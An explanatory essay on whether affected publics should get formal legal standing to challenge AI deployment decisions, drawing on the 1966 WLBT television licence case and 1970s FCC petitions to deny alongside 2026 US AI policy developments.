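# Giving affected publics formal standing in oversight of AI deployment decisions

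## What standing is and who gets a hearing when AI is deployed

Standing is the legal right to take part in an agency or court proceeding as a party. The decision-maker must answer a party's arguments, and a party may appeal. Anyone may write to a regulator, but the regulator can often ignore a letter from someone without standing.

The question of standing now arises for artificial intelligence because companies and governments make many deployment decisions (decisions to release, adopt, permit or keep running an AI system or the facilities it depends on). Some of the effects fall on an affected public, meaning people other than the regulated company, its rivals and the regulator. Such publics include benefits claimants whose files an algorithm sorts and families living downwind of a data centre's gas turbines.

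US broadcasting is the natural comparison because a station needs a government licence and must serve the public interest, but its audience has no contract to enforce. In 1966 a federal court let members of a station's audience oppose its licence renewal as parties, so there are now decades of evidence about how people have used that right.

### Standing before an agency and standing in court

Standing before an agency depends mostly on the statute that governs the agency. US regulatory statutes use phrases such as "party in interest" or "person aggrieved", and agencies and courts argue over whom they cover. The Constitution also limits federal courts to actual "cases" and "controversies", so a person who sues there must normally show an injury of their own. Someone can therefore be a party before an agency and still be unable to challenge its decision in federal court.

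The early rules favoured businesses. *The Law of Administrative Standing and the Public Right of Intervention*, a law review note written soon after the 1966 ruling, traces how they developed. Before 1940 a challenger generally had to show that a decision affected a legal right. The note calls this test circular: the law protected an interest only if its holder had standing, and the holder had standing only if the law protected the interest. Then, in *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let an existing broadcaster appeal against a new competitor's licence because it stood to lose money. That loss was not itself an issue for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses stations. It gave the broadcaster standing, but the broadcaster was then supposed to argue about the public interest.

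In a 1943 case, stations that feared electrical interference gained standing, and later courts broadened the economic test considerably. By 1958 Philco, a manufacturer, could oppose the renewal of an NBC station's licence on the ground that NBC's parent company, RCA, made rival products and gained an advertising advantage from the station. Courts still did not grant standing to viewers.

### Complainant, commenter, party, plaintiff

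A complainant can at most require the authority to receive the complaint and read it. Under the FCC's rules of the 1960s, a person without standing could file an informal objection, but the Commission did not have to issue a statement of findings in response. *The Law of Administrative Standing and the Public Right of Intervention* points out that this could leave no record of what the Commission had done with the objection, and so nothing for a court to review.

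In US notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and must answer the significant ones. If it doesn't, a court can send the rule back. But commenters cannot cross-examine anyone, and the agency may answer a good objection and go ahead anyway. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar duty to answer people who contest decisions made with AI. The authority would have to respond to substantial points and keep a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed.

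A party with standing can make an agency give reasons for its decision and sometimes hold a hearing. At the FCC, a party did this by filing a petition to deny, which formally asked the Commission to refuse a licence, renewal or transfer. If the Commission granted the licence anyway, it had to state why. It had to hold an evidentiary hearing, with sworn witnesses and cross-examination, only if a substantial question of fact remained or if it could not otherwise find that the licence served the public interest. Even a party with full standing could therefore be refused a hearing, but it could challenge that refusal in court.

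A plaintiff can ask a judge to order an authority or a company to stop. Some statutes allow this through a citizen suit, in which a private person enforces a public legal duty, and others through a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue the violator directly. This is the strongest position and usually the most expensive. It is weaker than it seems against an agency, since judges often only send the decision back for the agency to reconsider. The law review note lists seven court rulings from 1955 to 1964 after which the FCC reconsidered a case and affirmed its original decision. In one exception, a dispute over moving a radio station, the courts sent the case back three times, and the FCC reversed itself eight years after its first decision.

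*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of those who build, run or govern AI systems. The main forms it identifies are direct appeals to organisations or regulators, public protests, and lawsuits. Appeals and protests are at one end of the range and lawsuits at the other, with little in between that requires an agency to answer or hear a party. Part of this gap exists because the study excluded consultation and feedback to focus on open challenges. The study also selected well-documented, high-impact cases, so they can't be used to estimate how often challenges succeed.

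Their list of institutional responses is still useful. Institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to contest, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or made tactical concessions and delayed. Several of these are much easier when an institution doesn't have to reply to anyone. A duty to give reasons on a record that a court may later read makes it riskier for an institution to stay silent, even if it doesn't make the institution agree with its critics.

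### The private attorney general, and the case against

The standard argument for letting someone with no legal right of their own challenge a regulator dates from a 1943 case, *Associated Industries v. Ickes*. Judge Jerome Frank reasoned that a court may hear the Attorney General argue that an agency has exceeded its powers, although the Attorney General has suffered no injury. A citizen who brings the same challenge can be treated as a "private attorney general", who litigates on the public's behalf. The Supreme Court later vacated the judgment because the dispute had become moot, but the idea persisted.

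The argument for giving the public a hearing is that nobody else reliably speaks for it. Regulators miss things, lack staff, or grow close to the companies they see every week. Competitors object only while it is profitable. *The Law of Administrative Standing and the Public Right of Intervention* gives the example of KGMO, a radio station that challenged a proposed competitor in an appeals court and won a new review. The FCC then decided to examine KGMO's own licence renewal in the same hearing. Both stations soon decided that the proceeding would be too expensive and asked the Commission to license them both, which it did. The case ended without an answer to the supposed public question of whether the area could support two stations.

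From a few such stories the note draws the "inescapable" conclusion that private parties care only about their private interests. That may be true of their motives, but their challenges can still benefit the public. Philco's self-interested challenge led to testimony that NBC had forced Westinghouse to trade away its Philadelphia station by threatening to withdraw NBC affiliation, and the FCC ordered NBC to give the station back. The better argument for public standing is that a rival can drop an issue when its own interest changes.

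Opponents worry first about delay, a concern with some historical basis. Before 1939 the FCC let almost anyone intervene, and so many people did that it tightened its rules to protect its efficiency. Opponents also worry about extortion. Filing an objection costs little compared with what a long delay costs the applicant, so a challenger can offer to withdraw the objection for a payment. Finally, they worry that a group claiming to speak for the public may represent only its founders.

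The 1966 court left the FCC some ways to deal with these problems. The Commission could require a group to show that it represented an appreciable segment of the audience, and it could choose one group when several wanted to make the same case. According to the note, the expense of a hearing will also keep out people who are not serious. But expense keeps out serious people who are poor, too. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, list shortages of money and technical expertise among the common barriers for civil society groups in technology governance. Standing may be worth little to a group without a lawyer or an expert witness.

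### Four kinds of deployment decision

Who decides, and whether an outsider has any formal route, depends heavily on the kind of deployment.

When a company releases a model, the company makes the decision, and the affected public has no formal way to be heard. The US government has nonetheless become involved, as the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 shows. *Executive Order 14409* (2026) required agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government.

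The process looked less voluntary in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described as a ban on foreigners using Fable. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events do look a lot like companies asking for permission.

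The government's review framework does not look like a licensing proceeding that an outsider could join. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government finished the framework in August and had still not published it in mid-October. Large companies had read it while open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. If some developers cannot see the rules, the public has even less access. Just Security, a law and policy site, pointed out that a compulsory permit would also need authority from an existing or new statute.

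Companies sometimes consult the public. Anthropic, for example, recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. Cohen and Suzor object that in such exercises the company controls the questions and what happens to the answers. The participants are closer to commenters than to parties, but they lack the right to a reply that commenters have.

A public agency decides for itself whether to adopt an AI system. In North Carolina, state policy requires an agency that uses AI to help determine who is eligible for benefits to notify the people the AI may affect, but the same policy denies them any enforceable right. A claimant who loses benefits can appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and then the courts, but that appeal concerns the claimant's own case and comes after the system is already running. A claimant who never learns that AI was involved also has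 little reason to raise it.

A machine may need a regulator's permission before it can operate. In California, the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers, and outsiders can file formal protests. Some activists in San Francisco instead put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. Cohen and Suzor mention them as a reminder that not all opposition will, or should, go through official channels.

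A data centre or its power plant may also need a permit from a public authority. In Memphis, the county health department took public comments before deciding on an air permit for the gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. Zoning boards commonly hold hearings too. Opponents can succeed. Pi and colleagues mention local activists who blocked data centres in Indiana and Missouri.

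Formal routes to a hearing are best developed where older law already required a permit, for a vehicle on a public road or a turbine that pollutes the air. As a result, a neighbour can object to a data centre's emissions but usually cannot use the same proceeding to object to the models trained there.

### Where can a person complain?

The November 2026 study *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) examines AI policy instruments provision by provision to establish four things: who is affected, what harm the state tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the decision. The title borrows two terms from the economist Amartya Sen, *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what they deliver to people.

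The team gathered 49 documents from 19 states, 31 from North Carolina and one from each of the other 18. A language model suggested thematic labels and researchers checked them, but the team based its findings about legal force on human reading, with a cutoff of September 8, 2026. It also interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council, five before the state published its AI roadmap in July and four afterwards. It scored only six instruments, all from North Carolina, on the full set of questions. The results for complaint and correction were as follows.

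| Instrument | Status | Where a person can complain | Who can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Use Framework | In effect as internal direction | No route specified | The agency; no right a person can enforce |
| Executive Order No. 24 | In effect | No individual procedure | Agency oversight teams; nothing binding for individuals |
| Statewide AI roadmap | Advisory | Feedback channel read by staff | No binding correction |
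| Senate Bill 735, on AI safety incidents | Proposed | No individual procedure | Attorney general |
| House Bill 934, on deepfakes | Proposed | Civil lawsuit | Courts |
| Session Law 2024-37, on AI-generated sexual imagery | In effect | Criminal report or civil lawsuit | Courts and prosecutors |

Three of the six give individuals no way to complain, one gives them a feedback channel, and two let an injured person sue. Only one of those two is in force, and it applies to people who make or spread sexual images, not to agencies that deploy faulty systems. Gaikwad and colleagues found no instrument in effect in the whole collection that creates an AI-specific right to challenge or correct a state decision made with AI.

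Six instruments from one state are a small basis for any general claim, and a single report on each of the other states cannot show what else that state has enacted. Colorado, for instance, replaced its AI law in May 2026 with one that gives consumers notice, correction and human review. The attorney general enforces the new law, which provides no private right of action.

The questions about complaint and correction also mostly concern what happens after a system has affected someone. The interviews give better evidence than the table about who has a say in whether to deploy it. One council member recalled that "there were no community voices, no activists" in the process, nor anyone to represent areas where data centres might go. Another heard from vendors more often than from constituents. The resulting roadmap set dates of December 2026 for its public feedback mechanism and March 2027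 for disclosing the use of AI in benefits decisions, but it named no statute, rule or contract clause that would let a claimant enforce either.

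## The WLBT case: how television viewers won standing

Television viewers won standing in 1966, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews FCC licensing decisions, decided *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC*. The case concerned WLBT, an NBC affiliate in Jackson, Mississippi, which Lamar Life Broadcasting had run since 1953. Almost 45 per cent of the people in its main service area were Black. Mills's *Changing Channels* (2004) reports that the station employed no Black staff and broadcast Sunday services from a white church but none from Black churches.

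### Nine years of complaints

The first complaint on record dates from 1955, when the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) alleged that WLBT had cut off a network programme during an appearance by the NAACP's general counsel, Thurgood Marshall, and had shown viewers a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". According to the FCC's account in *In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968), it sent the complaint to the station, received a general denial and did not pursue the complaint. In 1959 it told the NAACP that a station was free to drop a programme, but that a false sign would have been wrong. Nobody settled whether the station had used the sign that day. According to Pember (1971), in *The Broadcaster and the Public Interest*, a newspaper had quoted the station's manager, Fred Beard, boasting about it, but Beard said the paper had misquoted him.

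In 1957, during the fight over integrating a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas, WLBT broadcast a discussion by Mississippi's governor, a senator and a congressman. Medgar Evers, who led the NAACP's work in the state, asked for time to reply, and the station refused. Evers then asked the FCC for "equal time". The Commission replied that the equal-time rule applied only to candidates for office. Evers needed to cite the Fairness Doctrine, an FCC policy that required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial public issues. Pember points out that nobody at the Commission told him so. As a mere complainant, Evers had no way to make the agency overlook his mistake and consider the substance of his complaint.

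The Commission held up WLBT's 1958 renewal because of the complaints, then granted the usual three years because it considered the station's failures isolated. More complaints came in 1962, when James Meredith was about to become the first Black student at the University of Mississippi. Beard argued on air against his admission, and the station ran paid announcements in which the Jackson Citizens' Council, a segregationist group, blamed Communists for the racial unrest. The FCC sent two investigators to Mississippi. Evers finally appeared on WLBT in May 1963 to answer the mayor of Jackson, and an assassin shot him dead a few weeks later.

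### The monitoring study and the petition

Everett Parker, a minister, ran the Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ, a national Protestant denomination. He had looked at stations across the South and chosen WLBT because of its conduct. Most of the evidence against the station was what individual viewers remembered, and Parker wanted a record. The FCC asked stations about scattered days, such as a Monday in one month and a Tuesday in another. Parker's volunteers instead watched WLBT from sign-on to sign-off every day from March 1 to March 7, 1964.

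In a 2008 interview included in Democracy Now!'s *Remembering Everett Parker (1913-2015), Father of Media Reform Movement* (2015), Parker said the monitors were white residents of Jackson who worked in a house lent by a local family. He trained them but avoided learning their names so that he could not identify anyone when he testified. He said that years later, people in Jackson remembered how many television sets had gone into the house, identified the family and drove them out of town. Parker was 95 when he gave the interview and got some dates wrong, but Mills also reports that he trained white volunteers and that joining them was a serious decision in those years.

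WLBT applied for renewal on March 3, in the middle of the monitored week. On April 15 Parker's office and two Black civil rights leaders filed a ten-page petition to deny the renewal. The two leaders were Aaron Henry, president of the state NAACP, and the Reverend Robert L. T. Smith, who had run for Congress in 1962 and could not buy time on WLBT until Eleanor Roosevelt and other national figures took up his cause. A United Church of Christ congregation at Tougaloo, within the station's area, joined them in June.

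The petitioners accused WLBT of shutting Black people out and presenting only the segregationist side of racial questions. They also complained that it ran too many commercials and discriminated against local Catholic activities. They claimed standing partly because the station had refused some of them a chance to answer their critics. They also claimed to represent the nearly half of the audience whose views the station ignored, as well as the audience as a whole, arguing that white viewers also had a right to hear a balanced discussion.

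In May 1965 the Commission voted 4–2 to dismiss the petition for lack of standing, saying the petitioners had suffered no injury that the general public had not. It still considered their allegations as an informal objection, and concluded that they raised serious issues and that whether to hold a hearing was "a close question". It renewed WLBT's licence for one year without a hearing, on condition that the station obey the Fairness Doctrine strictly, talk to community leaders including civil rights activists, stop discriminatory programming at once and report on its progress.

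The Commission justified the renewal by saying that Jackson was in the middle of a racial crisis and needed what a well-run station could contribute. Henry Geller, the FCC's general counsel, had argued for a hearing and lost, and then had to write the opinion. He later told Mills that its reasoning was "really totally wrong".

### Why rivals could object and viewers could not

The Commission recognised only economic loss and electrical interference as injuries that gave standing. The rule on economic loss came from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940). A newspaper in Dubuque, Iowa, wanted to open a radio station. The owners of a station across the Mississippi River objected that the area did not have enough advertising or talent for both, and showed they were already losing money. The Court held that the FCC did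 not have to weigh a rival's losses for their own sake, because Congress had meant to protect the public and had left broadcasters to compete.

The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed the owners to appeal. The statute gave that right to any "person aggrieved" by a licensing decision, and the phrase had to apply to someone. The justices suggested that Congress may have thought only someone who stood to lose money would have enough interest to bring the Commission's legal errors before a court. Two years later, in another radio case, the Court said explicitly that such litigants had standing "only as representatives of the public interest".

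Electrical interference became the second ground for standing, after economic loss, in the D.C. Circuit's *National Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1943), known as the KOA case. The judges saw that a test based on money alone would exclude educational and other non-profit stations. The FCC had opposed both grounds, economic loss in *Sanders Brothers* and interference in KOA, but by 1965 it was defending them as the only possible ones.

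### The 1966 opinion

The D.C. Circuit reversed the Commission on March 25, 1966. Judge Warren Burger, who later became Chief Justice, wrote the opinion. He treated standing as a practical device for keeping out people with no genuine stake in a proceeding. The FCC's rule did this badly because it gave standing to Philco, whose dispute with the owner of an NBC station was about selling appliances, but denied it to viewers.

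Burger saw nothing new in letting consumers challenge regulators. Courts had already heard challenges from coal buyers over a price order, a transit rider over a fare increase and a margarine eater over its ingredients. The FCC had not explained why a viewer was different. Viewers also had money at stake, since by one NBC executive's estimate they had spent $40 billion on television equipment, perhaps twenty times what the broadcasters had invested. The comparison with other consumers is a little generous, because a fare increase costs each rider money, while the loss to a viewer who never hears the other side of an argument can't be measured. Burger's best precedent was a 1950 case in which the Supreme Court let a railway passenger contest rules that allowed segregated dining cars.

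He also argued that a broadcast licence gives a station free and exclusive use of a scarce public resource in return for enforceable duties, whereas a newspaper's owners may run it as they please. This part of the argument is hard to extend to a business that needs no licence.

The Commission's main reply was that Congress had already given it the job of protecting the public. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but noted that the Commission had admitted it could not monitor thousands of stations. Burger wrote that the Commission's ability to always represent listeners without their help was an assumption to work with only as long as it held up, and that experience had now shown it to be false. Most of the experience he cited came from the WLBT case. The Commission had done little in response to ten years of complaints, and without the petitioners it might well have renewed the licence routinely.

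Pember's figures support the judge, and they are stronger evidence about the FCC as a whole than one station's case. The FCC's renewal branch handled roughly 2,400 applications a year with seven lawyers, five broadcast analysts, three engineers, two accountants and some clerks. From 1934 to the summer of 1969, the Commission refused 43 renewals out of an estimated 50,000, fewer than one in a thousand. Most stations may have deserved renewal, but Pember found no sign that the FCC had ever revoked a licence for bad programming alone.

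Under *Sanders Brothers*, rival broadcasters were supposed to fill this gap, but Burger explained why they often would not object when a licence came up for renewal. A town with one station has no rival broadcaster. In a town with several, a competitor may welcome a weak rival, or may keep quiet in the hope that the others will return the favour. That left the viewers who were willing to bear the cost, and they were probably the only people with "a sufficient interest" to object. Burger took that phrase from *Sanders Brothers*, using the case that had given rivals standing to extend it to viewers.

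The FCC had warned that a "host of parties" would clog its proceedings. The D.C. Circuit thought the expense of taking part would prevent that, particularly since lawyers could not hope to be paid out of any winnings. The Commission had also undercut its own warning by insisting that it already read and considered such objections. When the hearing later opened, nobody else asked to take part, and the court took this as proof that it had been right. The proof is weak, because the monitors had gone to great lengths to stay anonymous, and fear may have kept people in Jackson away in 1967 as effectively as cost.

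The ruling required the FCC to hear "responsible representatives" of the listening public, but not every viewer. These were groups with real roots in the community and broad rather than commercial concerns. Burger's examples were civic associations, professional societies, unions, churches and educational institutions. The FCC could write its own rules for choosing among them. A petition had to allege specific facts that, if true, would make renewal inconsistent with the public interest.

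Burger took this test from the FCC, which had described the petitioners as responsible community leaders even as it denied them standing. He set no minimum membership and no way to check whether the audience agreed with those who spoke for it. The test suits an established organisation such as a church better than a newly formed group of neighbours. Even the WLBT petitioners were only partly local, since a national denomination led the effort and only one of the two individuals lived in the station's main service area.

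The court limited its ruling to renewals because viewers have better evidence to offer at that stage. When the FCC grants a first licence, it has to predict how the station will perform from the promises and testimonials applicants supply. By the time of a renewal, the public has watched the station for at least three years and can compare what it promised with what it did. A licensee, like an elected official, must "run on his record". Viewers are good witnesses to what an existing station has broadcast, though they have little to offer on a new applicant's finances or transmitter.

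Winning standing did not by itself guarantee the petitioners a hearing. The FCC argued that it had accepted all their allegations, so no facts were in dispute. Burger answered that the Commission still needed a hearing unless it could find that renewal would serve the public interest, and the law did not allow that finding if the allegations were true. The Commission had found only that a reformed WLBT would serve the public interest, but the station denied any wrongdoing and had never offered to reform. The conditions attached to the licence added no protection because every licence already implied them. Burger compared the Commission to someone who sets a wolf to guard the sheep because no other guard is available.

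### What the court left open

Burger deliberately kept the ruling narrow. The D.C. Circuit held that the FCC must admit one or more of the petitioners, not that all of them had standing. It did not take away the licence. It also declined to say whether the station's good behaviour since June 1965 could count in its favour, and it did not say who would carry the burden of proof; both omissions caused problems within months.

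All the parties in the case assumed that the test for standing before the Commission was the same as the test for appealing to a court, and the judges accepted this. This mattered much later, when the Supreme Court refused in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) to accept the public interest as a substitute for personal injury. Since then, a viewer's right to appeal has been less certain than the right to file a petition.

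### The hearing in Jackson

In May 1966 the Commission admitted the petitioners and ordered a hearing. It gave them the burden of proof on the two central questions, whether WLBT had allowed a fair discussion of public issues and whether it had opened its programmes to the significant groups in its area. The petitioners went back to the court, which declined to intervene, assuming the Commission meant only that they must produce some evidence first and the station would then have to answer it.

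Jay Kyle, the hearing examiner, read the order differently. When the petitioners' lawyer explained the court's view at the May 1967 hearing in Jackson, Kyle told him he could not shift the burden "by waving the magic wand". The burden mattered because the station had the logs, tapes and scripts, while the viewers mostly had their memories. Kenneth Cox, an FCC commissioner, had foreseen the problem. Viewers could testify that they heard a segregationist argument, asked to reply and were refused, but they could not prove that the station never broadcast the other side when they were not watching.

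Kyle made some remarkable rulings on the evidence. The Reverend Edwin King testified that in 1963 a "cable trouble" sign had interrupted an NBC programme just as it reached a sit-in at the Woolworth's in Jackson. When he telephoned the station, the man who answered said it had cut the programme on purpose. Kyle struck this out because the man had refused to give his name. The station did have a telegram from the telephone company apologising for cable trouble. Kyle also excluded evidence about the Freedom Bookstore, a WLBT advertiser that the petitioners called segregationist, and the Commission later held the lack of such evidence against the petitioners. Kyle dismissed the monitoring study as worthless.

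On June 27, 1968, the FCC adopted most of Kyle's findings and renewed the licence for a full term, by five votes to two. It had listed five breaches of the Fairness Doctrine in 1965 but now found only one, the Citizens' Council announcements of 1962, which it excused as an isolated failure. It conceded that no Black person had appeared on "Teen Tempos", "Romper Room" or "Youth Speaks" between 1961 and 1964, but gave the station credit for improvements since then. It dismissed the monitoring study as a list and summary of local programmes that showed nothing about how well WLBT served its Black viewers. That was a fair criticism of a list of programmes, but a better analysis would have needed records that only the station held. The majority thanked the petitioners for "a valuable public service" and said the recent improvements were due in no small part to them.

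Cox and Nicholas Johnson dissented at length. In earlier cases, the FCC had refused to credit a station for improving after its renewal was in question, since any station will behave better while the regulator is watching. The dissenters thought that a station that could keep its licence by improving late had no reason to obey the law before then. They noted that WLBT's only religious programme for Black viewers before 1964 had run for fifteen minutes at 6:45 in the morning. They doubted that "a more flagrant, deliberate, and serious offender" against the Fairness Doctrine would ever come before them.

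### The 1969 ruling and the change of control

The case returned to the same court, and in June 1969 Burger wrote his last opinion there before he moved to the Supreme Court. He objected strongly that Kyle had treated the petitioners as plaintiffs who had to prove a case against a defendant. In the court's view, they were more like witnesses who bring evidence of a crime to a prosecutor, who then has a duty to investigate. Once the Commission let them in, it could not "sit back and simply provide a forum". Burger found a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee" and enough hostility from the examiner to make a fair hearing impossible. He added that the monitoring study was the sort of information the Commission complained it could not afford to gather, and that it had cost the public nothing.

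The court had already sent the case back once. This time it declared the record "beyond repair", vacated the renewal and told the FCC to invite applications for the channel. Lamar was free to apply again, so the common description of the ruling as revoking WLBT's licence is not quite accurate. Standing had almost proved useless to the petitioners. They had been parties for three years, with the right to call and question witnesses, and had lost on nearly every point because of how the burden of proof was assigned.

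Lamar kept the station until June 1971. Communications Improvement, Inc., a non-profit company with an integrated board, then ran it while five groups competed for the permanent licence. The new board hired William Dilday, who according to Mills was the first Black station manager in the country. The station's reporters covered stories it had never covered before, and their investigation into a leading state legislator's conflicts of interest won a Peabody award.

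The competition for the permanent licence lasted through the 1970s. Aaron Henry and Medgar Evers's brother Charles belonged to one of the five groups. Charles Evers published an autobiography admitting past involvement in gambling and prostitution, which led to the group's disqualification. An FCC judge chose a largely Republican group instead. A wealthy Texas banker paid to keep Henry's side in the case. The FCC reopened it over doubts about whether a board member of the winning group had told the truth, and the exhausted competitors eventually merged. On December 3, 1979, the FCC gave the licence to the merged company, in which Black shareholders held a majority. It took over in January 1980 with Henry as chairman.

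Lamar lost control of WLBT seven years and two months after the petition, and the permanent owner took over after fifteen years and nine months. Licences ran for three years, so Lamar broadcast for more than two full terms after viewers asked the FCC to stop it.

The station's behaviour changed before its ownership did. By the 1967 hearing it had dismissed Beard, hired Black announcers and begun to broadcast Black church services. Even Cox and Johnson, who called the improvements minimal, agreed that the petition had frightened the management. There were other pressures in Mississippi in those years, so the petition was not the only cause. But most of what the audience gained before 1971 came from the threat of losing the licence, when the petitioners had yet to win anything final.

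### What the petitioners had behind them

The United Church of Christ could pay for a long case. Parker recalled in the Democracy Now! interview that Paul Porter, a former FCC chairman who represented WLBT, threatened to keep the litigation going until it bankrupted the church. Parker replied that both of them would die and the church would still be there. His side also had experienced New York lawyers, one of whom, Orrin Judd, told him that everybody likes to make new law. Henry and Smith had been complaining about the station for years without that money or legal help.

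They also had written evidence, and the FCC's own finding was probably more important than the monitoring study. The FCC's investigators had been to Mississippi, and in 1965 the Commission found in writing that WLBT's programming was discriminatory. In 1968 it could not easily explain why the same facts justified a full renewal, and Burger held the earlier finding against it. A group starts from a much weaker position if the regulator has never commented on the station it is challenging.

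The facts were extreme, and WLBT hurt its own case by admitting nothing. In a footnote to its 1966 opinion, the D.C. Circuit said the FCC could take "calculated risks" on a licensee that "confesses the error of its ways". If WLBT had apologised in 1965 and promised to change, the court might well have upheld the one-year renewal.

Finally, the petitioners had judges who were willing to follow the case to its end. The court kept jurisdiction in 1966, so the Commission had to report its 1968 decision back to the court. Burger already knew the history when the case returned, and he could see how little of his first opinion the examiner had followed.

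## Petitions to deny in the 1970s: how they worked and how often they succeeded

Audience groups were slow to use the right that the WLBT petitioners had won. The FCC received two petitions against renewals in the year to June 1969, then 15, 38 and 68 in the next three years. By May 1977 it had received 360 in total, ordered hearings on at most 20 of them, and refused to renew the licences of one broadcaster. These figures come from *Reluctant Regulators* (1978), by Barry Cole and Mal Oettinger. Cole was a consultant inside the FCC from 1970 to 1975 and Oettinger had covered it as a journalist, so the book also describes what happened to a petition between the filing and the vote.

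Black organisations filed most of the early petitions. An FCC official put their share at 80 per cent in 1975, but by 1977 women's groups were filing almost as many.

### From filing to appeal

A station applied for renewal four months before its three-year licence expired, and petitioners then had to file by a deadline set in the FCC's rules. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit extended standing from groups to a single individual, as a representative of the listening public. *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a review by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the Commission never wrote the standards the court had invited in 1966 for choosing who could speak for an audience, and instead decided case by case.

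A group filing a petition to deny had to include an affidavit in which someone with personal knowledge of the specific facts swore to them, and it had to give the station a copy of the petition by the day it filed. The FCC treated petitions that fell short as informal objections. Congress had meant the standard to be demanding. The D.C. Circuit noted in *Stone v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972) that, according to a Senate report on the 1960 amendments, general allegations "on information and belief" would no longer be enough.

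The station answered with an opposition, usually supported by affidavits from its staff, and the petitioner could file a reply. FCC lawyers compared the filings and drafted a decision. They could not dismiss a petition themselves, so the commissioners had to vote on each one.

The FCC's vote depended on whether the filings left a "substantial and material question of fact", which would require an evidentiary hearing. A question was material if the answer would help decide whether renewal served the public interest. The FCC did not need a hearing on facts that both sides accepted, or on what conclusions to draw from them. It could explain a dismissal briefly, but it had to address every substantial issue.

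The petitioner could then appeal to the D.C. Circuit, which would reverse the FCC only if its decision was arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. The station normally stayed on the air throughout.

### Records petitioners could not see and applications stations could change

Petitioners had no power to obtain a station's records or question its staff before a hearing, though they often needed that evidence to get a hearing. The FCC thought such a power would encourage "a fishing expedition" by people with nothing more than a suspicion. This mattered most in complaints about hiring, where a group had to find an employee who would risk a job to help. Stations kept an annual employment report in a public file, but Bowie and Whitehead (1977), in *The Federal Communications Commission's Equal Employment Opportunity Regulation*, found that the Commission seldom considered such statistics sufficient.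 Both worked at Citizens Communications Center, a law firm that represented petitioners, and wanted the FCC to allow limited questioning whenever a station's figures looked very poor.

In 1971 a Mexican-American coalition in Albuquerque, New Mexico, asked to see three years of financial reports from a television station, KOB-TV, to find out how much profit the station put back into programmes. The FCC refused, saying that such a broad change of policy required a general rule. The coalition had expected that answer and had already asked for one. Nearly six years later the FCC had neither put the request for a rule out for comment nor dismissed it.

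The station could amend its renewal application at any time until the FCC ordered a hearing. If a group complained that the station promised too little local programming, the station could promise more and then tell the FCC that the complaint was untrue. The FCC normally did not let the petitioner comment on the change. In principle, it gave no credit for last-minute improvements in past programming, but it accepted new promises, new community surveys and, usually, new hiring.

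During its 1969–72 licence term, the television station WTVR in Richmond, Virginia, had one Black part-timer among 68 employees, and its sister radio stations had no Black employees among 26. The FCC renewed all the licences in 1975, on condition that the stations report on their hiring. In *Black Broadcasting Coalition of Richmond* (1977), the D.C. Circuit ordered a hearing, objecting that the Commission had waited three years and then looked only at employment after the term had ended. Cole and Oettinger say this was the first time since WLBT that the court had overturned a renewal granted over a citizen group's petition and ordered a hearing.

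In the same month, April 1977, panels of the court held in two other cases that petitioners should have a reasonable chance to put written questions to a station before the FCC decided whether to hold a hearing. These rulings came too late for nearly all of the 360 petitions.

### Two counts of petitions

GAO published a larger total than Cole and Oettinger, partly because it counted something different.

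| | Cole and Oettinger | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | Petitions against renewals | Petitions and informal objections |
| Period | July 1968 to May 1977 | January 1967 to November 1977 |
| Filings | 360 | 456 |
| Stations involved | 828 | 945, all commercial |
| Hearings ordered | At most 20 | No count |
| Renewals refused | One licensee, with eight stations | No count |

GAO's period starts earlier and ends later, and its total includes informal objections, which were easier to file. The total also leaves out public stations, and the only broadcaster that lost its licences was public.

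Cole and Oettinger's figures show that at most 5.6 per cent of petitions led to a hearing, or 6 per cent if the 26 still awaiting a decision are left out. Only one petition in 360, under 0.3 per cent, had led to a refusal, although some cases were still at the hearing stage and could have ended in one. By station, the FCC refused eight out of 828, about 1 per cent.

GAO reports an FCC official's estimate that about 90 per cent of alleged violations were dismissed or withdrawn without a hearing. Because a typical petition alleged several violations, this figure doesn't show what share of petitions failed or reached a hearing. Some groups withdrew because the station had agreed to what they wanted.

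Most stations never faced a challenge. From 1970 to 1977, the filings in GAO's count named an average of 117 stations a year, while the FCC handled about 3,000 renewals a year, so roughly one renewal in 25 faced an objection. One filing could name many stations, so the number of stations is a poor measure of how much work went into the challenges. In 1976, for example, 35 filings named 245 stations.

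The FCC rarely took a licence away for any reason. GAO found that the FCC had revoked 31 commercial licences and declined to renew 77 since 1934. Cole and Oettinger put the total licences lost at fewer than 150. Most belonged to small radio stations, some of whose owners had already given up. Common reasons for losing a licence were lying to the Commission, selling a station without permission and technical faults.

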